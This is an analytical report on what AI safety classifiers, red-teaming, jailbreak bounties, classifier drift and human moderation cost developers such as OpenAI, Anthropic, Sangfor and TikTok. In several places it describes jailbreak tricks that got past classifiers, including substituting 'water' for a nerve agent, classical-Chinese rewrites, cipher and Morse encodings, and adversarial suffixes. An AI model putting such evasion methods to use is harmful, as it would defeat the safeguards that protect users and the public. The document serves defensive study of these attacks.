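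Attackers also find gaps in the constitution. When Anthropic invited the public to attack the classifiers, one successful trick was to replace the name of a nerve agent with "water" throughout the conversation. Once staff know about such a trick, they can describe it in a sentence or two and generate thousands of examples, which makes the gap cheaper to fix. But a constitution does little to reduce the cost of finding the gap. In this public test, people took about 3,700 hours to find the successful methods, and Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes.

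### Reading the policy at the moment of judgement

A developer can avoid retraining altogether by giving the policy to a capable model along with each exchange. OpenAI does this with an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which reasons about how the policy applies to the content and gives a verdict. In October 2025 the company released two models that work the same way, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, which anyone can download and use with their own policies.

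OpenAI still needed human labels to build Safety Reasoner. It rewarded the model for matching experts' judgements on policy questions, to teach it how to apply a policy and not just what one policy says. Unlike the labels used to train an ordinary classifier, these remain useful when the policy changes.

This flexibility is most useful when OpenAI launches a new model and does not yet know how people will misuse it. The company often starts with strict policies and devotes substantial resources to applying them carefully, then adjusts them as it learns more. Changing a policy is faster than retraining a classifier. A developer with only an ordinary classifier would have to guess the right policy before launch, or collect new labels while users waited.

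Safety reasoning requires extra compute. If it takes 16 per cent of total compute, as it has in some OpenAI launches, and the other 84 per cent goes to the models being protected, the overhead is 16 / 84, or 19 per cent. For every $1 billion spent on those models, the developer would spend another $190 million on safety reasoning. The 16 per cent figure is a 2025 maximum for launches, when OpenAI is most cautious, so the usual overhead may be much lower.

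The model uses the extra compute to process the policy and to generate its reasoning. With a 3,000-token policy like Pinterest's and a 500-token exchange, it has to process seven times as much text as the exchange alone. The policy is the same each time, so a developer can store and reuse most of the computation for it, but the model has to generate new reasoning for every case.

On topics such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI limits the cost of Safety Reasoner by running it only on exchanges that its topic classifiers flag. Sometimes the check runs in the background while the user reads the answer. This avoids a delay, but the user may see part of a harmful answer before the system intervenes.

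A model that can follow different written policies may still apply them inaccurately. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a test in which each model judged content under several policies at once, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the gold set on every policy. Safety Reasoner got 52.2 per cent right, the larger public model 46.3 per cent and the smaller one 43.6 per cent. GPT-5, then OpenAI's main reasoning model, got 43.2 per cent.

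These scores understate the models' accuracy on each policy, because one error on any policy makes the whole answer wrong. With ten policies and unrelated errors, a model that was right 93.7 per cent of the time on each would score about 52 per cent overall. The gap between the two public models is small, and they tied on OpenAI's older moderation test, so a developer may save money and lose little accuracy by choosing the one with a sixth of the parameters.

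OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. Whether this saves money depends on how many exchanges the developer has to check. Suppose 30,000 labels cost $4.50 each, for a total of $135,000, and a model that reads the policy costs 50 cents more per thousand checks than a trained classifier. The developer would recover the cost of the labels after 270 million checks.

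If 5 per cent of exchanges need this check, a service with a billion exchanges a day would reach that number in less than six days, while one with a million a day would need almost 15 years. A policy-reading model therefore suits small services, new rules and rare cases. A very large service has good reason to replace it with a trained classifier once a rule stops changing, and could use the policy-reading model to label the training data, with experts checking a sample.

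### What people still have to do

The table shows what a developer must do when it changes a rule, and which compute costs grow with the number of exchanges.

| Use of the text | Work after a rule change | Compute that grows with use |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | New AI-written examples or comparisons, retraining, testing | Almost none |
| Generating classifier data | New synthetic examples, retraining, testing | Running the classifier |
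| Reading the policy for each case | Editing the policy, testing | Reading and reasoning about each case |

Training from written principles can largely eliminate the cost of collecting human comparisons about harm in bulk, relabelling old examples after a policy change, and searching traffic for rare harmful examples to train on. AI models now do much of that work, so part of the expense moves from wages to compute. Developers pay for the compute used in model training and synthetic data once per version. Compute becomes a large recurring expense only when a model reasons about the policy for each exchange.

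People still write the principles, though AI can help. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* credits many people inside and outside the company and several Claude models. It is the final authority on how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, so a badly chosen sentence can affect every example generated from the document. A constitution for the whole model also has to cover situations its writers cannot list, which takes different skills from defining a forbidden chemical.

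Disputed cases still need experts. If a new policy produced 100 of them, and three experts at $300 an hour each spent half an hour on every case, settling them would cost $45,000, six times the cost of generating the half-million synthetic examples. This cost depends on how many difficult distinctions the policy contains, not on how many people use the service.

Testing is harder to reduce, because developers still need independent human labels to catch mistakes shared by the AI that writes the examples and the AI that grades the results. The reasoning that Safety Reasoner writes out is a less reliable check than those labels. OpenAI warns that the written reasoning of the model's public versions can include invented content that does not reflect the policy they were given.

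AI can now do some of the research too. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training methods for ten known problems, including deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. The best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on larger models. But every problem already had a public benchmark the agents could use to measure progress. When a new kind of failure appears, someone first has to notice it, decide what counts as success, and build the test.

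## Finding new failures and retraining classifiers

Attackers keep finding new kinds of requests that a deployed classifier misses. Each time, the developer has to find the failure, gather examples, retrain the classifier, check that the new version does not flag too many harmless exchanges, and release it. Retraining a small classifier now costs a few hundred dollars, but finding failures and checking the new version still take people's time and cost far more.

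### One update from start to finish

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, sells a classifier that businesses use to screen their AI models' traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents took over most of the work of updating the classifier in April 2026.

An update starts when a customer, a researcher or one of Sangfor's own testers finds something the classifier misses. In one case, attackers rewrote harmful requests in classical Chinese. In another, people asked for help with gambling in messages that looked like ordinary conversation. Software also searches the traffic for groups of at least 30 conversations unlike anything in the training data. Staff then decide whether the threat is real, describe it and collect at least 30 examples, which takes about two hours.

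AI models then spend about five hours writing 4,000 new examples, half of them harmful. For gambling, the harmless half includes advice against it. Checking the labels and removing many of the examples that the current classifier already handles well takes another three hours. Training takes about six hours on eight graphics processors. If the new classifier falls just short of the required standard, the system adds a corrective stage of about eight hours. The whole update takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 when staff labelled the examples and retrained the classifier by hand.

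The direct cost of retraining the classifier is very low, at an estimated $384. If a processor costs $3 an hour, the 48 processor-hours of training cost $144. Writing 4,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each costs $60 at $15 per million tokens, and two hours of staff time at $90 an hour cost $180. A classifier with more than this one's 1.7 billion parameters would cost more to train, mostly because it would need more compute.

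Sangfor releases a new version of its classifier if its F1 score on the new threat is at least 95 out of 100 and its score on every earlier threat has fallen by no more than 5 points. This rule is too lenient for a large chatbot. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, a classifier that caught every attack could wrongly flag 10.5 per cent of the harmless ones and still score 95. Sangfor's results were better than the rule requires. The version trained on gambling wrongly flagged 1.5 per cent of the harmless test examples. This rose to 8.8 per cent when the team trained it only on examples that were difficult for the old version, because most of those were harmful and the classifier learned to flag too much.

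A developer aiming for a false positive rate of 0.05 per cent needs a stricter test, such as running the new version in the background on live traffic without acting on its flags. Measuring such a low rate to within a tenth of its value takes about 770,000 harmless exchanges, which should produce about 385 false flags. A service with a billion exchanges a day collects that many in about a minute, while one with 100,000 a day needs more than a week. In both cases, someone has to read the flags. At three minutes each, that takes nearly 20 hours, ten times as much staff time as the rest of Sangfor's update, and costs about $1,800.

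| Step | What sets the cost | When it recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the failure | Testers' hours, prizes, compute for searching traffic | All the time, with extra rounds for new models |
| Gathering examples | Experts' time to define the problem | For each new kind of attack or change of policy |
| Retraining | Size of the classifier and its training set | For each update, and for each new model if the classifier is a probe |
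| Testing for false positives | Number of flags people must read, for each policy and language | For each update |
| Release | Final review and a way to restore the old version | For each update |

Retraining gets slowly more expensive because Sangfor starts from the same base model each time and includes the examples from every earlier threat, with each round adding roughly 2,000 to 2,800 more. Retraining this way keeps the classifier able to detect old attacks and lets staff discard a bad update without side effects.

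### Why small tests miss rare failures

Sangfor usually learns of a failure after it happens. Developers would rather find failures before release, but tests of a few thousand queries are too small to reveal rare ones. If a model gives a harmful answer to one query in a million, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing the problem. A service with a billion exchanges a day would produce about 1,000 such answers daily, and its classifiers would have to catch them.

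Jones and colleagues found a way to learn from tests in which the model gives no harmful answers. A language model's output is partly random, so it may refuse the same query 999 times and answer it once. The chance that a query draws a harmful answer is its *elicitation probability*, *p*. Two queries that the model refused in a test can have very different values of *p*, and the highest values show how close the model came to failing.

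The next step is to predict how high *p* will go when people send many more queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

They then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the score of the most dangerous query among *n* rises linearly with log *n*. The researchers fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries they expect after release.

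Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries works once in 100 million tries, or 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 works once in 10,000 tries, or 10⁻⁴. A tenfold rise in queries has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will work once in 100 tries, and the most dangerous of 100,000 once in ten. A developer could make this forecast even if the model refused every time during testing.

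The team tested the method on queries that an AI had written to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 per cent across all the test sizes they tried. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is.

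A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is good enough to decide whether a risk needs attention, but not to set a precise safety budget. The largest jump in the experiments was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold jump. The forecast also relies on people sending the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Attackers change tactics when the old ones stop working, so forecasting works better for accidental failures and known attacks than for new ones.

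The experiments mostly measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but leaves out every other wording. Measuring the chance of any harmful answer normally means generating thousands of answers to each query. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why so many are needed. The team gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests when asked each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent when asked each one 10,000 times.

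They reduced the work with importance sampling, an older technique for estimating rare events. They altered the model's activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers much more often, and then corrected for the change:

estimated risk = average of *h* × (probability from the real model / probability from the unsafe version)

Here *h* is 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the real model to produce a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. The estimates matched those from brute force but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

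At 500 tokens per answer and $15 per million tokens, generating 10,000 answers to each of the 313 requests would cost about $23,500. With 1,000 answers each, the cost would fall to $2,350. But the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. One model, Phi-4, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobia, and a 19 per cent chance when the same question was worded slightly differently. Testing 25 versions of every request, with 1,000 answers to each version, would raise the cost to almost $59,000.

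A large developer can easily afford this for each new model. The cost depends on how many harms and wordings it tests, not on how many people use the model. However, Angell and colleagues tested only small models on single questions, and simulating long conversations or work by AI agents would cost more.

### Paying people to find new attacks

Statistical methods can estimate how often known kinds of request will succeed, but they cannot find new kinds of attack, so developers pay for red-teaming. 183 people spent 3,000 hours attacking Anthropic's first prototype, which would cost $270,000 at the median rate of $90 an hour.

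Prizes are cheaper because the developer pays only for successful attacks. OpenAI has repeatedly offered them for universal jailbreaks that get its models to answer dangerous questions about biology. Its *Bio bug bounty* covered ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) followed in August 2025, and the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) in April 2026. Each offered $25,000 for the first complete success. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, doubled the reward to $50,000 and announced that testing would move on to GPT-5.6.

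Anthropic also repeats its tests for new models. When one bug bounty programme ended in May 2025, its participants moved straight to another that tested the classifiers on Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic, *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). Outside companies run contests too, such as Gray Swan's, which has a $300,000 prize fund for jailbreaking models from leading developers (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

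These sums are small for companies of this size, but they leave out the staff who design the questions, judge the entries and fix the weaknesses that testers find. Prizes also shift part of the cost to testers who win nothing. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newest classifiers and found only one serious weakness, so most of that work probably earned little or nothing. A developer that relies on prizes needs enough skilled people who are willing to work without guaranteed pay.

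Finding a failure gets more expensive as safeguards improve. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found jailbreaks in every leading system it examined. For some models, the time needed rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. At $90 an hour, the cost of finding one jailbreak would rise from $15 to $630. Developers benefit when the extra work makes attackers give up, but it also raises their own cost of finding the remaining weaknesses.

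Davies attributes the improvement to engineering work on safeguards. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, and differences in capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance. A developer therefore can't expect the next model to need less red-teaming just because it is more capable. Protection also varies by subject. Testers needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only ten minutes for other kinds of harmful content, which suggests developers have concentrated their spending on the most dangerous subjects.

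### How quickly a classifier goes out of date

A classifier that passes every test at release still gets worse as attacks change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this in *JailbreaksOverTime* with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They trained a classifier on the first month's data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2 to 5.5 per cent. At a service that receives 10,000 harmful exchanges a day, misses would rise from 20 to 550 a day.

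Piet and colleagues found a cheaper way to keep a classifier up to date than having people label new examples every week. Each week, the current classifier labelled the new queries, and the team trained the next version on those labels. After the first month, nobody labelled anything by hand. At a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, this method reduced misses from about 4 to 0.3 per cent, averaged over the period. Retraining on correct labels for every query did no better.

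Self-labelling works when attacks change gradually. If this week's jailbreaks are mostly small variations on last week's, the classifier recognises nearly all of them, and the next version learns the new wording from those labels. Repeating this process lets the classifier keep up even when the attacks eventually become very different from the original jailbreaks.

This process fails when a new attack differs sharply from earlier ones. If the classifier labels the attack "harmless", its successor learns the same mistake from that label. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attacks, absent from the training data, that add strange-looking text to a request. Among the attempts that drew harmful answers, the retrained classifier caught only 14 per cent of one kind and 10 per cent of the other.

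A second method detects jailbreaks by their effect on a model instead of their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, software separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful request. It then attaches the same jailbreak to ten other harmful requests and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the software flags the jailbreak as universal. In testing, this caught 79 and 51 per cent of the successful new attacks.

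The method makes ten extra queries for each exchange it checks, which would take a lot of compute on all traffic, so it runs only after another classifier has flagged an answer as harmful. It also wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless queries, too many for a system that retrains itself without supervision. It is more useful for finding a few new attacks that staff can examine and add to the training set.

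The savings from self-labelling depend on having enough correct labels at the start. When the team had correct labels for only the first week, weekly self-labelling missed 2.7 per cent of jailbreaks, even at a higher false positive rate of 0.3 per cent, and retraining every two months was no better than not retraining at all. Self-labelling also did worse with a smaller classifier. With a model a third of the size, it missed 5.4 per cent of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1 per cent, while correct human labels kept misses to 0.3 per cent. Using a smaller classifier to save compute can therefore mean spending more on labels.

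Live traffic is probably harder than this test. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 templates, which the researchers combined with different harmful requests and sampled according to their popularity on a website. Reusing templates made the jailbreaks change more gradually. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not know about the classifier or try to defeat it. Their results show that correcting routine drift can take very little effort, but a determined attacker has a strong incentive to make the kind of abrupt change that self-labelling cannot handle.

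### Updating within hours

Once someone spots a new attack, the aim is to block its variations before many people use them. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) showed in *Rapid Response* how to do this from a single example. They gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it apply the same trick to other harmful requests until it had 1,000 new examples. They repeated this for six kinds of attack and used the results, along with ordinary queries, to retrain a classifier that checks prompts.

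The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for the original kinds of attack and more than 15 for altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the classifier had seen other ciphers. The researchers adjusted the threshold to keep refusals at about the same level, and the classifier refused only slightly more ordinary queries. Generating more variations helped much more than using a better model to write them. Six thousand examples of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $90 at the prices used above, so a developer can afford to generate many.

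This method depends on someone noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a slower check would find it after the model had answered, but Sangfor's experience suggests that finding it is the hardest part. Ming and colleagues compared their system at Sangfor with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains itself when it detects unusual prompts. AdaptiveGuard handled role-play and other odd-looking jailbreaks well, but it scored only 19 out of 100 on a new kind of political misinformation because the messages looked normal and never triggered an update. Sangfor's system scored 99 after staff had identified the problem.

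A developer can avoid retraining by storing labelled examples and showing a language model the ones most similar to each new case it judges. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* that this lets Google act against new kinds of prohibited advertising within days. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a similar system in which staff respond to a policy change by relabelling the stored cases it affects. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first set of cases, and the team accepted each batch only when agreement in a blind second review exceeded 95 per cent.

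Looking up examples reduces the work of each update but adds work to every check, so it is better suited to policies that change often than to high-volume screening under stable rules. It also has trouble with attacks unlike any of the stored examples. Ming and colleagues make this criticism of systems that store past attacks, which they say generalise poorly to variations.

Other recent systems try to find attacks before real attackers do. *DARWIN* (2026) trains a classifier against an AI that keeps developing new jailbreaks, and reports that the classifier caught an average of 95 per cent of unsafe prompts across nine tests. This figure does not measure false positives. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) updates its defences using both outside sources and its own results, and both kinds of update improved detection. Such systems replace some human red-teaming with compute, which developers can buy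 in whatever quantity they choose. However, the systems are still most likely to find attacks similar to those their designers anticipated.

When a new problem requires a policy change, human work takes up most of the time. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Rules Fall Short*, measured this at TikTok. Staff used to take 25.8 days: 4.1 to identify a new kind of problem video, 7.4 to agree that existing policy did not cover it, and 14.3 to rewrite the policy. An AI agent now finds the problem and drafts the change in 0.7 days, and human review takes another 7 days, or 91 per cent of the new 7.7-day total.

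They also have good reason to be careful, because the best version of the agent scored only about 60 out of 100 at distinguishing harmless videos, known problems, variations on them and entirely new problems. The agent needs 12.5 processor-hours to examine 30,000 videos a day, which would cost less than $40 at $3 an hour. Speeding up the review would save more time than speeding up the agent any further, but it could put a badly drafted rule into force. After the policy changes, people still have to label videos under the new rules before engineers can train a classifier.

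### Users, attackers and the number of updates

Most of these costs do not rise directly with use. Sangfor needed 15 updates in two months because it found 15 new threats. Its system completed 14 of the updates, but staff took over the other after two failed attempts because the AI models wrote poor examples in the language of the attack. TikTok's reviews follow new kinds of content, and OpenAI's bounties follow new models. If the number of users doubled but attacks, policies and models stayed the same, none of these developers would need more updates.

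The annual cost of updates is also small compared with the cost of screening and review. At Sangfor's pace of 90 updates a year, and at about $2,200 each including the stricter test for false positives, updates would cost roughly $200,000 a year. The hypothetical service with a billion exchanges a day spends $850,000 a day on reviewers. Even with ten times as many updates at ten times the cost each, the total of $20 million a year would pay for less than a month of review.

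Use still has an indirect effect, because a developer has to decide how often to update. Suppose that without updates the miss rate rises steadily by *d* over a year, and that each update returns it to its starting level. With *k* updates a year, the average increase is *d* / 2*k*. If the service receives *A* attacks a year, each miss does harm worth *h*, and each update costs *U*, then:

yearly cost = *k* × *U* + *h* × *A* × *d* / 2*k*

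The total is lowest when:

*k* = √(*h* × *A* × *d* / 2*U*)

If a hundredfold rise in users brings a hundredfold rise in attacks, the best number of updates rises tenfold, so spending on updates grows much more slowly than use. A developer that only wants to keep its miss rate constant needs no extra updates, but one that wants to limit the total number of misses from drift would need a hundred times as many.

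Very frequent retraining adds little protection against slow drift. In Piet and colleagues' data, a classifier that started with a full month of correct labels did as well in the final month with monthly retraining as with weekly. Very frequent updates help mainly against sudden attacks, and the developer can make these updates only as fast as it discovers the attacks.

A growing service may also reveal more new failures because its users are more varied. Sangfor learned of several new kinds of harm from its customers, and a new bank customer may bring problems that a car maker never had. The number of different customers, languages and uses is therefore a better guide to the need for updates than the number of exchanges. Popularity also attracts attackers. Each of these studies followed a single company or dataset, so they can't show how much of an increase in attacks comes from popularity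 and how much from attackers getting better tools.

Sangfor's system needs staff approval before it starts an update, which is the only routine step people still perform. Ming and colleagues keep this step on purpose, because attackers could otherwise corrupt the training data by feeding misleading messages into the traffic. The two hours that staff spend on each threat are the main protection against such attacks.

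## Human review, appeals and incident response

AI models now do most of the work of updating a classifier, but people still have to handle some of what it flags. They settle ambiguous cases, read appeals, prepare legally required reports and respond when someone's life may be in danger. These cases arrive every day, and their number depends on the developer's rules and detection tools as well as on its users. People also lead the response to serious incidents, which are rare but can cost millions of dollars each.

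### From a flag to an investigator

In its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act, OpenAI describes how it handles images of child abuse. Software checks every image and video uploaded to its consumer products. To find known abuse images it uses hash matching, and to find new ones it uses a classifier from Thorn, a non-profit that makes child-protection tools. When the classifier flags a file, the system temporarily removes it and a moderator examines it. If the moderator judges it illegal, OpenAI deletes it permanently and reports it to the clearing house NCMEC. If not, staff check it against OpenAI's own rules.

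Software records each account's violations and sends warnings. Human reviewers typically find the violations that lead to a ban, and internal experts check the reviewers' work. Investigators also look for fraud and scams without waiting for a flag.

A case becomes more expensive to review as it moves from software to moderators to investigators. Suppose software dismisses 950,000 of a million flags, and moderators paid $40 an hour spend three minutes on each of the other 50,000. Their work costs $100,000. If they pass 500 cases to investigators, who earn $90 an hour and spend two hours on each, that costs another $90,000. One per cent of the cases that people see would account for almost half the cost of human review. Reducing false flags would mainly save moderators' time, while a rise in serious abuse would mainly add to investigators' work.

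Handling user reports also takes staff. In *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate describes a test in September 2025. Researchers used the account of a fictional 13-year-old in Ireland to report 20 harmful ChatGPT answers. In two weeks OpenAI replied once, seven days after the report. Twenty reports from one account are too few to judge the whole system, and OpenAI may have acted on some without replying.

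Threats to life leave much less time, though software can take the first step. According to Better Internet for Kids (2026), a European online safety programme, OpenAI directs teenagers who show signs of self-harm to a helpline chosen with the help of a service called ThroughLine. Calling the police requires more judgement, because a mistake could send armed officers to the home of someone writing a crime novel. The DSA requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life.

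Governments also ask developers for information in emergencies. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, along with 766 ordinary ones. That is only about one emergency request a week, but someone has to be available at any hour. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five full-time staff once holidays and illness are included. Covering ten languages this way would take 50 people, even if no requests arrived during most shifts. This cost grows with the number of languages and hardly at all with the number of users.

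### Bans and appeals

Anthropic has published its enforcement figures every six months. The table combines its totals for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and early 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The latest appeal figures come from *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 that cites Anthropic.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Successful appeals |
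|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Account bans fell by more than a third in early 2025, then doubled, then rose almost eightfold. The number of people using Claude is very unlikely to have changed in the same way. A ban also doesn't always involve a harmful request. By January 2026, Anthropic described its bans as covering breaches of its terms of service and its rules on which countries may use Claude, whereas earlier it had mentioned only its usage policy. One spammer can open thousands of accounts, so better detection of fake accounts could add millions of bans even if ordinary people's behavior stayed the same.

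Appeals have risen roughly in line with bans, at between 33 and 51 per 1,000 bans. There were 398,000 appeals in early 2026, or about 2,200 a day. If each took ten minutes and a reviewer worked six hours a day, Anthropic would have needed about 61 reviewers on duty every day, compared with eight in the previous half-year. A change in detection can therefore suddenly increase the need for appeal staff, even when use grows steadily.

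The low success rate of appeals can't show whether appeals are almost useless or whether Anthropic would rather ban too many people than too few, though 新智元 treats it as a sign of both. Many people who broke the rules may appeal anyway, and some who did nothing wrong may give up. The rate also rose from 3.3 to 10.6 per cent in the latest period, either because more of the bans were mistaken or because reviewers became more willing to reverse them. Anthropic overturned about one ban in 270 on appeal, compared with one in 850 in the previous half-year. If only a third of wrongly banned users appealed successfully, the number of mistaken bans would be 126,000, not just the 42,000 overturned on appeal.

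Software probably decides most of these bans. In early 2026 Anthropic banned about 63,000 accounts a day, and spending three minutes on each would have taken 525 reviewers. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says classifiers built on Claude power its detection and enforcement. For many users, no person may look at the case until they appeal. Reviewing only the 398,000 appeals takes far less work than reviewing all 11.4 million bans, but users banned by mistake go without their accounts until someone reads their appeal.

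AI could make appeals cheaper too. Ten minutes of review for each of the 398,000 appeals would cost about $2.7 million at $40 an hour. Suppose a model read 10,000 tokens of the account's history and wrote a summary that reduced the reviewer's time to four minutes. At $15 per million tokens, the model would cost $60,000 and the reviewers $1.1 million, a saving of about $1.5 million. The DSA limits how much of this work AI can do, because online platforms may not decide complaints by automated means alone.

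Social platforms reverse a much larger share of their decisions. According to the European Commission, users have appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems since the DSA took effect, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them. Most platform decisions concern a single post or a limit on who can see it, so the rate is a poor guide to how often an AI developer should expect to reverse a ban.

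### What child-safety counts measure

American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material once they become aware of it but does not require them to search for it, so the number of reports a company makes depends partly on how hard it looks.

OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024. It sent 75,027 in the first half of 2025, according to its report on that period, and 126,597 in the first half of 2026. The first increase was 79-fold. User growth can explain at most a sevenfold increase, because ChatGPT already had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and had about 700 million in mid-2025. Reports per weekly user therefore rose at least elevenfold.

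OpenAI has attributed the rest mainly to new features that let people upload images and to more staff and tools for reviewing reports. The timing of its work with Thorn may have contributed as well, since the two announced their partnership only in April 2024. The number of reports is roughly:

reports = users × uploads per user × share that is abusive × recall × share that staff process

Several moderate changes can multiply into a large increase in reports. In a hypothetical case where the number of users rose fivefold, uploads per user rose fourfold, and recall and the share processed each doubled, reports would rise 80-fold even if the share of uploads showing abuse stayed the same.

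The second increase was much smaller, at 69 per cent, and closer to the growth in users. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 71 per cent between mid-2025 and November 2026, though that period is several months longer than the one between the two counts. Reports may follow use more closely once a developer is scanning nearly everything and has enough staff, but two data points are not enough to be sure.

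Anthropic's reports followed a similar pattern, with 421 pieces of content in late 2024, 613 in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. When describing its detection methods, Anthropic mentioned only hash matching for early 2025, but for late 2025 it added classifiers, which can also find new images. This change probably explains much of the eightfold increase.

The law affects the totals too. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* describes a 158 per cent rise in reports of online enticement of children and a 323 per cent rise in reports of child sex trafficking, and attributes these partly to a 2024 law that made companies report both. NCMEC also received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI, but that figure is a poor guide to how many people misuse AI. More than 1.1 million of the reports came from Amazon's AI services, which had found possible abuse images in training data, and contained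 no information that could lead police to an offender or a victim. About 182,000 others involved people possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material.

The number of reports OpenAI files can exceed the number of offenders, because the company may file several reports about one user or one image and adds further reports when it learns more about a serious case.

If staff spent ten minutes preparing each of OpenAI's 126,597 reports, the work would take about 21,000 hours over six months, enough to occupy roughly 28 people. Moderators could easily spend longer than that on the false alarms they have to examine first. A developer can save time by sending reports with little detail, but this moves work to NCMEC and the police. More than 10 per cent of industry reports in 2025 lacked enough information for NCMEC to determine where the offence had happened. NCMEC escalated about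 53,000 urgent reports that year, or one in 400 of the total, and found them partly by having staff read chats and files.

Hash matching spares NCMEC's analysts much repeated work, because only 48 per cent of the images and 28 per cent of the videos that companies sent in 2025 were unique. Before NCMEC shares a hash with companies, analysts review the image or video at least three times. These reviews are worthwhile because dozens of companies can use the same hash to find more copies.

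### More users and fewer moderators

Large social platforms have published staffing numbers for longer than AI developers have, and these show that human review does not have to grow in line with use. The table compares the number of TikTok moderators covering the European Union with TikTok's monthly users there. The data come from Euronews (2024), Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok’s latest EU report reveals content removals and user growth*, Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million* and Social Media Today.

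| Period | Moderators | Users | Users per moderator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | 6,287 | 135.9 million | 21,600 |
| Late 2024 | 5,807 | 159.1 million | 27,400 |
| Late 2025 | 3,674 | 178 million | 48,400 |
| Early 2026 | 3,738 | 189 million | 50,600 |

Between late 2023 and early 2026, TikTok's users rose by 39 per cent and its moderators fell by 41 per cent. To keep its late-2023 ratio of moderators to users, TikTok would have needed about 8,700 moderators in early 2026, some 5,000 more than it had. At $200 a day for 250 days a year, the additional moderators would have cost about $250 million a year. TikTok had to spend part of any saving on automated systems, which made 94.1 per cent of its roughly 104 million removals in early 2026 without human review.

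Meta's count of moderators for the EU has also fallen, from about 7,700 in March 2026 to about 5,900 in the company's next report, according to Social Media Today. Facebook's European audience was roughly flat while Instagram's grew. Meta had already said it planned to replace some human moderation with AI.

Moderation may get worse when staffing falls. In late 2025 TikTok removed about 112 million items, 93.8 per cent of them automatically, and later confirmed 97.6 per cent of the automated decisions as correct. The other 2.4 per cent would amount to about 2.5 million wrongful removals in six months. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reported 99.2 per cent accuracy for the first half of that year. The error rate seems to have tripled, but the later figures also cover more types of content, including comments for the first time. Comparisons with earlier years are rough because the first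 reports to use the European Commission's common templates appeared only in February 2026.

*Trading nuance for scale* found that, across the EU, automated moderation was associated with faster decisions that varied less by country than manual ones. A platform that cuts staff may therefore act faster but miss local meanings. Each language a platform covers also needs a minimum number of moderators, however few people speak it. Euronews reported in 2024 that TikTok had six moderators for Estonian and eight for Croatian, who also handled Serbian, but none dedicated to Irish or Maltese.

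### Why private conversations are different

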